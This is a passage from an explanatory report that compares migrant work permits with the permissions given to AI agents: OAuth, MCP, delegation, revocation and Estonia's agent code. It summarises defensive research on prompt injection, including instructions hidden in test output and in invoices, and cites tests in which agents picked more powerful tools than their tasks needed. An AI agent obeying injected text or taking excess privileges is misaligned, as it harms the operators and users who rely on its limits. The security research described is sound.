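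Naidu and colleagues compared workers whose contracts happened to end shortly before the reform with those whose contracts ended shortly after it. This was a good comparison because a contract that ended in February 2011 had usually begun in February 2008, when neither the worker nor the employer could have planned for the reform. The study combined government contract records with the payroll records of a company that paid 427,265 workers at 20,366 firms between 2009 and 2012.

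Real earnings rose by more than 10 per cent for workers whose contracts ended after the reform. The monthly rate at which they changed employer at the end of a contract more than doubled but stayed below one per cent, so most of the gain went to people who did not move. Employers had to pay these workers more because they could now leave. Workers also became about four percentage points less likely to leave the country in the month their contract ended, and firms kept more of their existing workers.

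Economists call an employer's power to hold down pay in this way monopsony. In a simple version of the theory, the wage depends on how readily workers respond to it:

wage = marginal product × ε / (1 + ε)

The marginal product is what one more worker adds to the firm's output. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the firm's supply of workers grows when it raises pay by one per cent. If workers cannot move to another employer in the country, ε is low, because few of them leave when the firm cuts pay. As more firms compete for the same workers, ε rises and the wage approaches the marginal product.

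Naidu and colleagues estimate that firms paid existing migrants about 56 per cent of their marginal product (what they added to output) before the reform and up to 73 per cent afterwards. In the formula above, those shares correspond to elasticities of about 1.3 and 2.7. One employer had complained to a newspaper that "now we will lose this control" because of the reform.

The reform was worse for migrants who had not yet arrived. Firms that had more contracts ending after January 2011 hired fewer new migrants and paid them less at first. The hiring result is less certain than the result for existing workers' pay, because it varied more across different groups of firms. But it fits the economists' model, in which a firm that keeps more of its experienced workers needs fewer recruits.

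The study's payroll records also leave out hours worked, so part of the increase in earnings could come from longer hours. The contract records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals. And the Emirates had tied workers to their employers unusually tightly, so a similar reform in Poland or Germany might have a smaller effect.

Research on France and the United States supports the same mechanism but does not test a change in tied permits. In *Monopsony, Efficiency, and the Regularization of Undocumented Immigrants*, Borjas and Edo (2023) found that France's granting of legal status to undocumented migrants under President Mitterrand raised employment and wages for low-skilled men, both immigrant and French-born, and increased GDP by more than 1 per cent. An undocumented worker is in a weaker position than one with a tied permit, so the size of this effect is a poor guide to what loosening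 a permit would achieve.

The American study, *Monopsony and the wage effects of migration*, concludes that employers' power over migrants can also reduce what they pay local workers. If firms must pay both groups the same wage for the same job, a larger share of migrants gives them a reason to pay everyone less. This weakens the common defence that tied permits protect local workers, because a tie may stop a migrant from taking a local worker's job and still lower that worker's pay.

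### The case for keeping a tie

Employers defend tied permits by arguing that recruitment is expensive. A firm may pay for an agency, a flight, housing and training before a worker produces anything. If the worker can leave in the first week, a rival gets a trained employee without paying those costs, and fewer firms will want to recruit abroad.

The fall in new hiring in the Emirates is only weak evidence for this. Workers there could leave freely only when a contract ended, so most employers had already had three years to recover their recruitment costs. Naidu and colleagues attribute the fall to firms keeping more of their existing workers, not to firms being unable to recover those costs. A short minimum stay, like the six months in the Single Permit Directive, addresses the employers' concern more directly than a tie that lasts as long as the permit.

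Governments have a different reason. A ministry that admits 500 nurses because hospitals lack them wants them to work as nurses, but the permit doesn't have to name a hospital to achieve this. The Blue Card keeps its holders in highly qualified work after they are free to change employer, and a permit for nurses could keep them in nursing in the same way.

The strongest argument for ties is political. Naidu and colleagues cite Ruhs's finding that the countries that admit the most migrants also restrict them most. If voters or employers accept large numbers of foreign workers only on strict terms, looser terms may mean that fewer people can come, and those who miss out lose a great deal. In a later experiment, reported in *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs*, Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2023) worked with construction companies to offer jobs in the Emirates at random to several thousand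 applicants in India. Those who received an offer earned 30 per cent more than those who did not.

A poor worker might reasonably prefer a tied job abroad to no job abroad, but that does not justify every part of the tie. For example, governments could let workers leave an employer who withholds wages without harming honest employers.

### Whether the objection applies to software

An AI agent earns no wage for its operator to hold down, so the evidence from the Emirates gives no reason to let an agent move freely between operators.

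A tie could weaken the operator's bargaining position instead. Suppose a public authority approved one developer's invoice agent for use by one firm, and took six months to approve a replacement. The developer could then raise its price by nearly as much as it would cost the firm to go six months without an agent. The EU's remedy for workers would help here too. The authority could let the firm switch to another approved agent by giving notice, and keep the right to object within 30 days.

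The comparison would be more troubling if some AI systems had interests of their own. Some people argue that they do not, because having interests requires the capacity to feel, and a language model that writes about its wishes is reproducing patterns from human writing. Others argue that the capacity to feel may depend on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, so nobody can yet rule out that some present or future systems have it, and their makers should take inexpensive precautions.

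Even on the second view, it is unclear whether a tie to one operator would harm the agent. A tie harms migrants because it keeps them from a better life elsewhere. If an AI system had interests, it might care more about the kind of task it had to perform, or whether it could stop, than about which operator it worked for. The objection to ties should therefore carry little weight for present agents. Whether AI systems have interests matters more for how people treat them than for which operator their permission names.

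### What the state loses when the worker cannot quit or complain

A tied worker who reports abuse risks losing the right to stay in the country, which is one reason abuse under tied permits stays hidden. The European Union tries to reduce that risk. The preamble to the Single Permit Directive recognises that foreign workers may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences, so trade unions and other bodies can help enforce their rights.

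These protections also help the state, because a worker sees things that an inspector does not. When Ana moves from the warehouse to the packing machine, she knows about it months before anyone checks the firm's records. She can refuse, resign or call the labour inspectorate. Many resignations from the same firm are also a warning sign, and the firm has to pay to replace the workers.

Software provides this check only if its developer builds it in. The developer of Microsoft's invoice agent, for example, designed it to ask a supervisor about an unknown supplier. That works well against a stranger's forged invoice, but not if the supervisor is committing the fraud. A human clerk could then go to the police or the tax office, or leave the job. The agent would keep drafting invoices unless its developer had given it a way to refuse.

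A developer could build an agent that reports suspected fraud to an outside body, but its reports would be less reliable than a worker's. A clerk who reports an employer takes a personal risk, which makes the accusation somewhat more credible, whereas an agent risks nothing. A single fault could also make thousands of copies of the agent send the same false alarm, and somebody could hide text in an invoice to make an agent accuse an honest supplier. An authority could treat these reports as a reason to look at the records, but should not punish anyone based on them alone.

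Other people can supply part of what is missing. The operator's own staff can complain if the law protects them, and customers can report errors. An outside auditor can inspect a record of the agent's actions that the operator cannot alter. A regulator that ties agents to operators would need more of these checks than a labour inspectorate does, because agents will not quit a bad operator.

### Permissions that widen over time

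The Blue Card gives its holder more freedom after 12 months of legal employment, however well she has worked. The engineer needs only to have kept a job that meets the conditions, and nobody assesses her code. A firm might also give an AI agent more freedom in stages, letting its invoice agent draft payments at first, then send small ones, then larger ones. If the firm copied the Blue Card, the agent would move to the next stage after a set time, however well it had handled payments.

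Time is a sensible measure for a person because a year of work and salary payments is good evidence that the job was genuine, and a fixed date lets the holder plan ahead. For software, the number of cases is more informative, since one agent may process 20 invoices in a year and another 20,000. If an agent handles *n* independent cases without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 correct invoices, that limit is about one in 1,000.

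This calculation assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones, but a fraudster has reason to wait until the agent can pay large sums before sending a forged one. Before raising the agent's limit, an operator should therefore test it on forged invoices as well as count its ordinary successes.

Supervision can also make an agent's record look better than it is. If a clerk corrected 50 of the first 3,000 drafts before they went out, the accounts show no errors even though the agent made 50. The operator has to count those corrections before deciding that the clerk is no longer needed. The record may also stop being a good guide to the agent's performance when the developer updates the underlying model.

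The Blue Card adds the right to move to another employer, which is one of the least suitable freedoms for an agent to earn. An engineer takes her skill and judgement with her, but an invoice agent that worked well with one firm's suppliers, instructions and supervisors may do badly with another's. A good record is a better reason to let the agent handle larger payments for the same operator than to let it work for a new one.

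An authority could place some of its trust in the operator. The Blue Card directive lets states offer simpler procedures to "recognised employers", and if an employer loses that status, the usual conditions apply when its workers renew their cards. The authority could let operators with a good record start new agents after giving notice, and require the others to wait for approval.

An operator could also withdraw an agent's extra freedom more easily than a state can withdraw a worker's. Once a Blue Card holder has worked for 12 months, the state cannot resume labour market checks when she changes jobs in that country, because she needs to rely on her rights. An agent has no such need, so if its error rate rises, the operator can lower its payment limit the same day, provided that software can enforce the limit. Access tokens are a common way to do this.

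## Access tokens: how AI agents receive permissions today

Most access tokens are issued under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another on a user's behalf without learning the user's password. South and colleagues illustrate it with a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The standard dates from 2012, when the programs using it did a few predictable things, but AI agents now use it for work that nobody can fully list in advance.

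### How OAuth issues a token

Suppose the Warsaw firm keeps its supplier invoices with an online storage company, and its invoice agent needs to read them. The storage company runs an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and a separate service that holds the files. The agent gets access in five steps:

1. The agent sends the firm's accountant to the authorisation server with a list of the scopes it needs, such as permission to read one folder.
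2. The accountant logs in there and sees a page listing those scopes. She can agree or refuse.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The agent attaches the token to every request. The storage service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. If any check fails, it refuses.
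5. When the token expires, often after an hour, the agent can get a new one by presenting a refresh token, a longer-lived credential. The accountant does not have to log in again.

South and colleagues note that the designers of OAuth wanted access to continue while the user was offline. This lets the agent work through invoices overnight. It also means that the agent can keep getting new tokens for months after one click by the accountant.

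The accountant can choose only from the scopes the storage company has defined. If the narrowest one covers every file in the account, she has to grant access to all of them or do without the agent.

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service requires no further proof of identity, so a leaked token is a breach in itself. A thief who copied the agent's token could read the same folder until the token expired. A stolen work permit is much less useful, because the thief would also need the worker's passport and would have to match its photo.

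### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

A firm once needed separate custom software to connect its agent to a mailbox, a storage service and an accounting program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, gives these connections a common format. An MCP server sits in front of each service and offers the agent data to read and tools to use, such as "create draft invoice". MCP is more widely adopted than its rivals, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in to websites.

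The first version of MCP had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, a stricter revision of the standard. The agent's program now goes through the five steps above, and the MCP server checks the token whenever the agent uses a tool. To exchange the one-time code under OAuth 2.1, the agent must also prove that it started the request, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.

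MCP's guidance is to start with minimal scopes and request more when needed (*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, 2026). The invoice agent could begin with permission to read and request permission to create drafts when the first invoice arrives. If the accountant is away from her desk, the request can go to her phone under a related standard while the agent continues other work.

South describes two gaps in this arrangement. First, the token covers only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. The server needs its own access to the storage company, and MCP has no standard method for that, so an agent with a narrow token may depend on a server that can open every file. Second, MCP relied on a registration method that let any program sign itself up with a server and receive credentials without a link to a real developer or organisation. An agent could therefore have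 valid credentials but no identifiable operator, which a tied work permit rules out.

### Separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, calls sharing a login "impersonation". People do this when they give an agent their password. The report compares it to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club cannot tell which of you came in, and you cannot shut your friend out without changing your code.

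South and colleagues propose three credentials to replace this arrangement:

- A user ID token identifies the accountant. It already exists in OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its model, abilities and known limitations.
- A delegation token records that the accountant authorised this agent, for what purpose and until when. She signs it digitally, and it contains references to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.

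Before opening the folder, the storage company would verify all three with the accountant's login provider. Its records would then show both the accountant and the agent, and she could cancel the delegation without losing her own access.

The description of the agent's limitations is also useful. In one of South and colleagues' examples, an agent that can process only text logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone. If the credentials had stated this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

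South, who also led the work on these credentials, concludes in the OpenID Foundation paper that present standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and its tools and a user is present. They work less well when an agent needs access to another organisation with a different login system. No widely used protocol covers an agent that serves a whole team whose members have different permissions. An agent that uses a web browser as a person would avoids tokens, because the website receives the same clicks it would get from the user.

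Agents can also make too many decisions for anyone to approve one at a time. An agent told to improve an advertising budget may make hundreds of changes within seconds. A year after that paper, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) still describes the scopes in MCP's standard as coarse.

### The Polish permit rewritten as a token

A standard Polish work permit has seven main details, and five of them have a counterpart in a token.

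| On the permit | In the token | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's name and address | Operator | The Warsaw firm |
| Worker's identity | Agent identifier | The agent's registered number, model and version |
| Position or type of work | Scope | Read the invoice folder; create draft invoices |
| Working time | Usage limit | 200 drafts a day |
| Lowest pay | None | |
| Type of contract | None | |
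| Dates | Start and expiry | One hour from issue |

Terms on pay and contract type protect the worker. They do not apply to an agent, which needs neither a wage nor notice before dismissal.

The working time stated on a work permit helps officials detect undeclared hours. The equivalent for an agent is a usage limit, which instead caps the damage that a faulty or hijacked agent can do. The storage service or accounting system has to count the uses, since the agent could present the same token to several programs at once.

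An access token's expiry differs from a work permit's because the token can be renewed automatically, without anyone reviewing the case. A Polish permit can last three years because each application takes the employer and the governor time. A token can be limited to an hour because a computer renews it with almost no effort. The permit's last day corresponds more closely to a date on which the accountant's consent ends and the refresh token stops working.

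A bearer token may include an agent identifier, but it provides no way to check that the agent presenting the token is the one identified. Banks and other high-risk services can use sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the agent also proves that it holds a secret key. These are closer to a passport because they are tied to their holder, but someone who steals both the token and the key can still use them.

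A token also needs two details that the Polish permit lacks. It should specify which service may accept it, so that a token for the storage company cannot be used to access the bank account. It should also identify the person who delegated the authority, because naming only the Warsaw firm does not show whether an accountant or a trainee approved the access.

The larger difference is who issues the document. A governor grants a work permit to protect workers and the labour market, and can refuse even when the employer and the worker both agree. The storage company issues a token to protect its customer's files. If the customer consents, the company has little reason to care whether the agent is good at accounting.

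### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent often starts sub-agents to do parts of a task. The invoice agent might start one to check a supplier's details, which in turn starts another to look up the supplier's address. Under the rule of attenuation, authority can only stay the same or shrink at each step. If *A*₀ is the set of actions open to the invoice agent, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sets open to the two sub-agents, then

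*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂

where ⊇ means "contains all of". The invoice agent may read the folder, read supplier records and create drafts. The supplier checker needs only the supplier records, and the address checker needs one record. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. They add that OAuth's designers did not plan for long chains of this kind, which require a nest of tokens whose contents stay fixed after issue.

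South describes two ways to narrow a token. In one, token exchange, the agent returns to the authorisation server and requests a weaker token for the sub-agent. The server can apply the firm's rules and keep a record, but each exchange takes time.

Other tokens, such as macaroons, let the agent add a restriction by itself. The agent feeds the token's signature and the new restriction into a one-way function, which produces a new signature:

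new signature = *H*(old signature, restriction)

It then gives the sub-agent the restricted token with only the new signature. The sub-agent can add more restrictions but cannot remove this one, because it cannot work out the old signature from the new one. The service knows the secret key behind the first signature, so it can repeat the whole calculation to check the result.

Bucci and colleagues argue that banning delegation altogether makes software less secure. Such a ban would resemble the Polish law that stops an ordinary employer from supplying its foreign workers to other firms. A program that cannot delegate can still share its password or forward another program's requests as its own, and the records then show the wrong program. Bucci and colleagues would rather permit delegation and record each step, so that each party answers for the one it appointed. They also hold that an agent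 can never be the responsible party, so the chain of delegation has to lead back to a person or an organisation.

Software can enforce this narrowing. In small controlled tests reported in *AGENTCAP* (2026), one such system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

Attenuating scope does not by itself limit quantity. If the invoice agent may create 200 drafts a day and starts 50 sub-agents, each with the same limit, the sub-agents can together create 10,000 drafts a day. A check of scope alone would pass them all, because none has a wider scope than the original agent. To limit the total, the operator has to make them share one allowance, which requires a central system to count the drafts.

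### How long a cancelled token keeps working

Suppose the authorisation server issues the invoice agent a token at 9:00, valid for one hour. At 9:05 the firm discovers that an attacker has taken control of the agent, and cancels the token. Many services check only a token's digital signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorisation server. A service like this would accept the token for another 55 minutes. If the agent makes two requests a second, that allows

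55 × 60 × 2 = 6,600 requests

after the firm has withdrawn its permission. The administrator's screen would meanwhile show the token as cancelled.

The surest remedy is for the service to check with the authorisation server before every action. Cancellation then stops the agent at once, but each request is slower, and all work halts if the server fails. The firm could use shorter-lived tokens instead. If each token lasted five minutes, the attacker could make at most 600 requests after cancellation, but the agent would have to renew its token 12 times an hour. The firm must also cancel the refresh token, or the attacker can use it to obtain a new access token.

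South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. With a token that works 100 times, an agent can take at most 100 harmful actions, however late the cancellation arrives. An honest agent making two requests a second would need a new token every 50 seconds. A firm could combine these methods according to the stakes, with short-lived tokens for reading invoices and a fresh check for each payment.

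Sub-agents make cancellation harder. If the invoice agent has narrowed its own token and passed it on, the authorisation server may have no record of the narrower token. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved". Each narrower token could contain the original's identifier, which the service would check against a list of cancelled tokens. But the service would then need updates to the list from the authorisation server, and avoiding such contact was much of the appeal of letting agents narrow tokens themselves.

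An approved action can also take effect after the agent has lost permission for it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. While it waits, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, but the program that handles the queue treats the order as already approved. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority. If the system approved the order under version 41 and the current version is 42, the last checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the broker. The same check would stop a supplier payment that an agent scheduled on Monday for Friday if the firm lowered the agent's limit on Wednesday.

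### What least privilege prevents and what it costs

Agents do not reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30 per cent of cases. Several research groups have therefore built software that limits an agent from outside. Tests of this software need to measure both the attacks it stops and the legitimate work it still allows, because software that blocked everything would stop every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for tests to also count wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users.

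*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks each of an agent's actions against a list of rules about tools and the values the agent may give them. A rule might let the agent send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but only to the user. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. A separate logic program compares the old rules with the new ones. It automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's powers, but changes that widen them need approval.

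Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The researchers approved every widening of the agent's permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the changes on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of changes needed a decision. That person knew what to look for, so a hurried accountant might do worse.

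Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, studied how much access an agent needs. They used the OAuth scopes of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, to work out which permissions include others. When an agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it and requests the user's approval for any that are missing, as phones do for apps. They also used the method to find six real connections between AI products and outside services with more access than they needed.

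MiniScope slows the agent by only a few per cent, so most of the burden falls on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, people may well start approving requests without thinking. Zhu and colleagues had language models write the test requests because they could not get real users' private data.

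The third experiment tested attenuation directly. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) gave a team of coding agents five small programs to repair. One agent coordinated the work, one ran tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. They hid an instruction in one of five places, such as the test output, telling the agents to do something the repair did not need. They compared four ways of setting permissions, with 75 runs of each.

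| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

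The general list hardly helped because it did not forbid the ordinary-looking actions that the hidden instructions called for. The shared policy had to let every agent edit code because one of them needed to. Under CapScope, the agent that ran the tests could read a malicious instruction in the output but could not edit the program.

CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the arrangement without limits, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In two of its seven failures, its permissions were too narrow. In two others, the agent that ran the tests worked out the right repair but could not make it, and nobody passed the work to the agent that could. In the remaining three, the agents ran out of time with the tests already passing. CapScope's average time was longer partly because some agents kept retrying a blocked action.

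All three successful attacks entered through an instruction file that the system loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that hidden text can influence which permissions the coordinator grants, and that some permissions are broader than necessary. The experiment covered only five small repairs and used one AI model, so it provides little evidence about long projects, where a planner would find it harder to predict what each agent needs.

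Newer models need less protection against familiar attacks. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all 20 AgentDojo banking attacks without any added defence. Adding a strict list of approved payees reduced completed tasks from 100 to 80 per cent because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. But the models had still attempted some of the attacker's actions, which the list stopped. The Qwen model that Bouras and colleagues tested in May 2026 tried to follow the hidden instruction in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs.

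These results suggest that the invoice agent should have separate permissions for reading, drafting and paying, and that the firm should refer blocked actions to a person. Firms routinely take on new suppliers, and a person can approve the first payment to one in a minute.

### Why "handles invoices" is harder to enforce than "may read this folder"

A storage service can enforce "may read this folder" by comparing a file's address with the address in the token. It can't enforce "handles invoices" this way, because that phrase describes a purpose, and the same action can serve a good purpose or a bad one. For example, an invoice agent that may read supplier invoices and email suppliers could use those two permissions to send one supplier's prices to a competing supplier. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. But this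 agent needs to send invoice details to the supplier that issued them, so a useful rule has to specify which information may go to which recipient.

A human clerk uses judgement to fill such gaps. Shajari observes that employees may choose not to do something they have permission to do because it would be improper or because they fear for their career. A developer cannot guarantee that an agent will notice what a clerk would.

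South and colleagues distinguish permission for tasks from permission for resources. They recommend limits on resources as the foundation, because these still apply if the model is misled. A language model could translate a request such as "work on project Alpha but stay out of the finance folders" into exact rules for the user to check before they take effect.

Sharma and colleagues try to limit an agent to its assigned task. They object that OAuth can permit an agent to make transfers but can't restrict it to a single transfer of $100 to Bob. An extension of the standard can specify the amount and the recipient, but then the user has to approve each payment separately, and some amounts are unknown in advance.

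In a system called PAuth, each service involved receives the user's instruction and works out which request it should expect. If the user says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account", Chase expects a payment to Citi equal to the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and refers a payment of $101 to the user. In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper requests.

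That result depends on clear instructions, which Sharma and colleagues assume the user has given. "Pay the invoices in this folder" is clear enough, but if one of the invoices is forged, an agent that pays it is still following the instruction. PAuth can establish that the agent did what the user asked, but not whether the supplier delivered the goods, because that happens outside the system.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose short-lived permissions based on the current task and on who supplied each piece of information, so that text in a document cannot determine where money is sent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to set permissions for the current task rather than for a lasting agent identity. A tied work permit, by contrast, binds one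 person to one job for years.

An operator can combine a standing permission with narrower tokens for each task. The standing permission could bar the invoice agent from ever paying more than €5,000 or opening personnel files, and each task could receive a narrower token within those limits. Similarly, an employer gives daily instructions to a worker whose permit lists only "warehouse worker".

The firm can then replace part of "handles invoices" with conditions that software can test. A matching purchase order must exist, the amount must agree with it, and the supplier's bank account must be the one the firm paid last time. Each condition will also stop some legitimate invoices, such as when a supplier changes banks, and a person has to deal with those.

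The firm sets these conditions itself, and no public record shows which agents are operating or who is responsible for them. A state register could provide one, and the idea is part of the debate over Estonia's proposed code for AI agents.

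## Estonia's proposed code for AI agents

Estonia's government plans to let people register an "agent code", a number that links a person to AI software acting in their name. A tax office or a bank could look up the number in a shared state register and see whom the software was acting for. On 12 November 2026, the cabinet approved a bill to create the code. The bill needs the consent of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law.

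### From announcement to bill

Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced the plan on 17 June 2026, after a meeting of his AI advisory board. The plan was broad at first, and would let AI act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A user might let an agent view data but not change it, or draw up payments only below a certain sum. The government wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all their data and services.

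Foreign headlines overstated the plan. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) implied that the codes already existed, and Bloomberg promised "legal rights" for bots in its headline. In *Built for Delegation*, Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, objected that nearly all the reports had missed the point. He argues that the plan only extends the country's existing system of delegation to software. He says it gives agents no new rights and no legal personhood, the status Harari warned about in Davos, though he qualifies that assurance with "(now)".

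According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), by October the plan would let only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government would see how the system worked before going further. The earlier version had included companies and allowed several agents per person.

The minister for the economy and industry, Liina Vahtras, gave ministries and other bodies 12 days to comment on the draft. The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости reported this deadline in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) and found that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers were already critical of the draft by 19 October. The cabinet approved the bill less than four weeks later.

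*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill amends the Public Information Act. That Act covers the state's databases as well as public access to official records, so it is a natural place for a new register, though a lawyer would not look there for rules on who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

### How the code would work

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code, the *isikukood*. State registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file their records under it. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. To log in or sign a document, a person also needs a PIN and either an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID.

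Estonians already use these numbers to act for one another. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in as herself, with rights that the company has given her. The tax and customs board alone offers more than 190 permissions. Each grant of rights, called a mandate, records who gives the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. An AI agent cannot currently hold a mandate because it has no number to identify it as the recipient.

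In August, before the bill appeared, Ilves described a design that would fill this gap. A person would request a second number in the same format as the personal code, probably beginning with 9. The first digit of a personal code shows the holder's sex and century of birth, and no living person's code begins with 9, so a service could recognise a machine from that digit. A separate register would link the new number to its owner.

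Suppose Mari, a freelance translator in Tartu, uses an AI agent for her bookkeeping. Today the agent might work in a session she opened with her ID card, and the tax board's records would show only Mari. With its own number, the agent could log in separately. The tax board would look up the number, find Mari's name and check what she had allowed. She might let the agent read last year's figures and prepare this year's return until 30 April, but keep the right to submit it.

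Accounts seem to differ on what the number identifies. Daily Baltic writes of one registered agent per person, which suggests a particular piece of software. Ilves describes a single machine identity for each person, through which any number of agents could work. He cites Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer, who notes that somebody might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on the same day. Vahtras seems closer to Ilves's view. She says the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

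If Ilves's reading is right, the limit of one per person matters much less, because Mari could run her bookkeeping agent and a travel agent under the same number. But the tax board's records would show only that one of Mari's agents had altered her return. To find out which one, an investigator would need records from Mari or the company that supplied the agent. And if the tax board blocked the number because one agent was faulty, it would shut out her other agents too.

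### What the code leaves to other systems

The June announcement promised limits on what an agent may do. Daily Baltic's account of the draft describes a number and a register but no list of permitted actions. In Ilves's design, mandates attached to the number set the limits, and the tax board or bank that holds the data would have to enforce them. Registration alone would therefore neither allow Mari's agent to file a return nor prevent it.

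Estonia has a head start here because many services can already enforce mandates. A company's bank account, for example, can have one user who views it, another who prepares payments and a board member who approves the large ones. A bank could give an agent the existing role of preparing payments. Public services have more to work out. The state's information system authority, RIA, is spending €1 million on a project to test permission checks and evidence of agents' actions in one complete service. The project, described in RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, will also look at where a person must approve or sign. It runs until April 2028, so Estonia could have a register of agents well before the results.

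The code contains little of what a work permit contains, as the seven questions from the comparison of work permits and invoice agents show. The right-hand column combines Daily Baltic's account of the draft with Ilves's description of the design.

| Question | Polish work permit | Estonian agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | The employer | The person for whom the agent will act |
| Whom does it name? | The employer and the worker | The person, and a machine identity linked to them |
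| What does it cover? | One position, on stated conditions | No particular task; separate mandates set the scope |
| Where is it valid? | Poland | Services that recognise the code |
| How long does it last? | Up to three years | The identity is lasting; each mandate has its own end date |
| Who can end it? | The provincial governor | The person can end a mandate |
| Who is punished for a breach? | The employer, and sometimes the worker | No penalty specific to the code; ordinary law applies |

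The code shares one valuable feature with the permit, a public record of who is responsible. An official who finds something wrong knows to contact Mari, just as an official would know to contact the Warsaw logistics firm that employed Ana. But a Polish governor also examines the employer and the job before work starts, and can later revoke the permit against the employer's wishes. Neither Daily Baltic nor Ilves describes an official who would judge whether Mari's agent is fit to prepare a tax return.

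Neither describes a duty to register. Polish law makes it an offence to employ a foreigner without a required permit, which gives employers a reason to apply. If registration is voluntary, a service can identify software by its agent code but cannot assume that the user of an ordinary personal code is human, because Mari could still let an agent use her own login.

A closer model is Estonia's e-Residency programme, which Vahtras used to run. It gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity for signing documents and managing an Estonian company from abroad, but no right to live or work in Estonia. The agent code would likewise identify an agent and leave someone else to decide what it may do.

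### What the experts object to

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments to the ministry, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared. It warned that adopting the text as it stood could be dangerous and advised the ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. The only government body to approve it was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet.

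Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, argues that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign that is as strong as an ID card or Smart-ID. This follows from Ilves's description of the personal code as only an address. Anyone can enter an address, so a service that relied on the agent code alone could not tell who had entered it.

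Strong proof is harder to arrange for software than for a person. Mari types in a PIN each time she signs, but an agent that works overnight has to hold its own key on a computer or in a data centre. An attacker who broke in there could use the key without Mari's ID card. Ansper warns that overall security could fall if agents had weaker security and users gave them broad authority. Estonians log in with their digital identities nearly 500 million times a year, by Ilves's count, so the country has a lot to lose if agents give attackers an easier way in.

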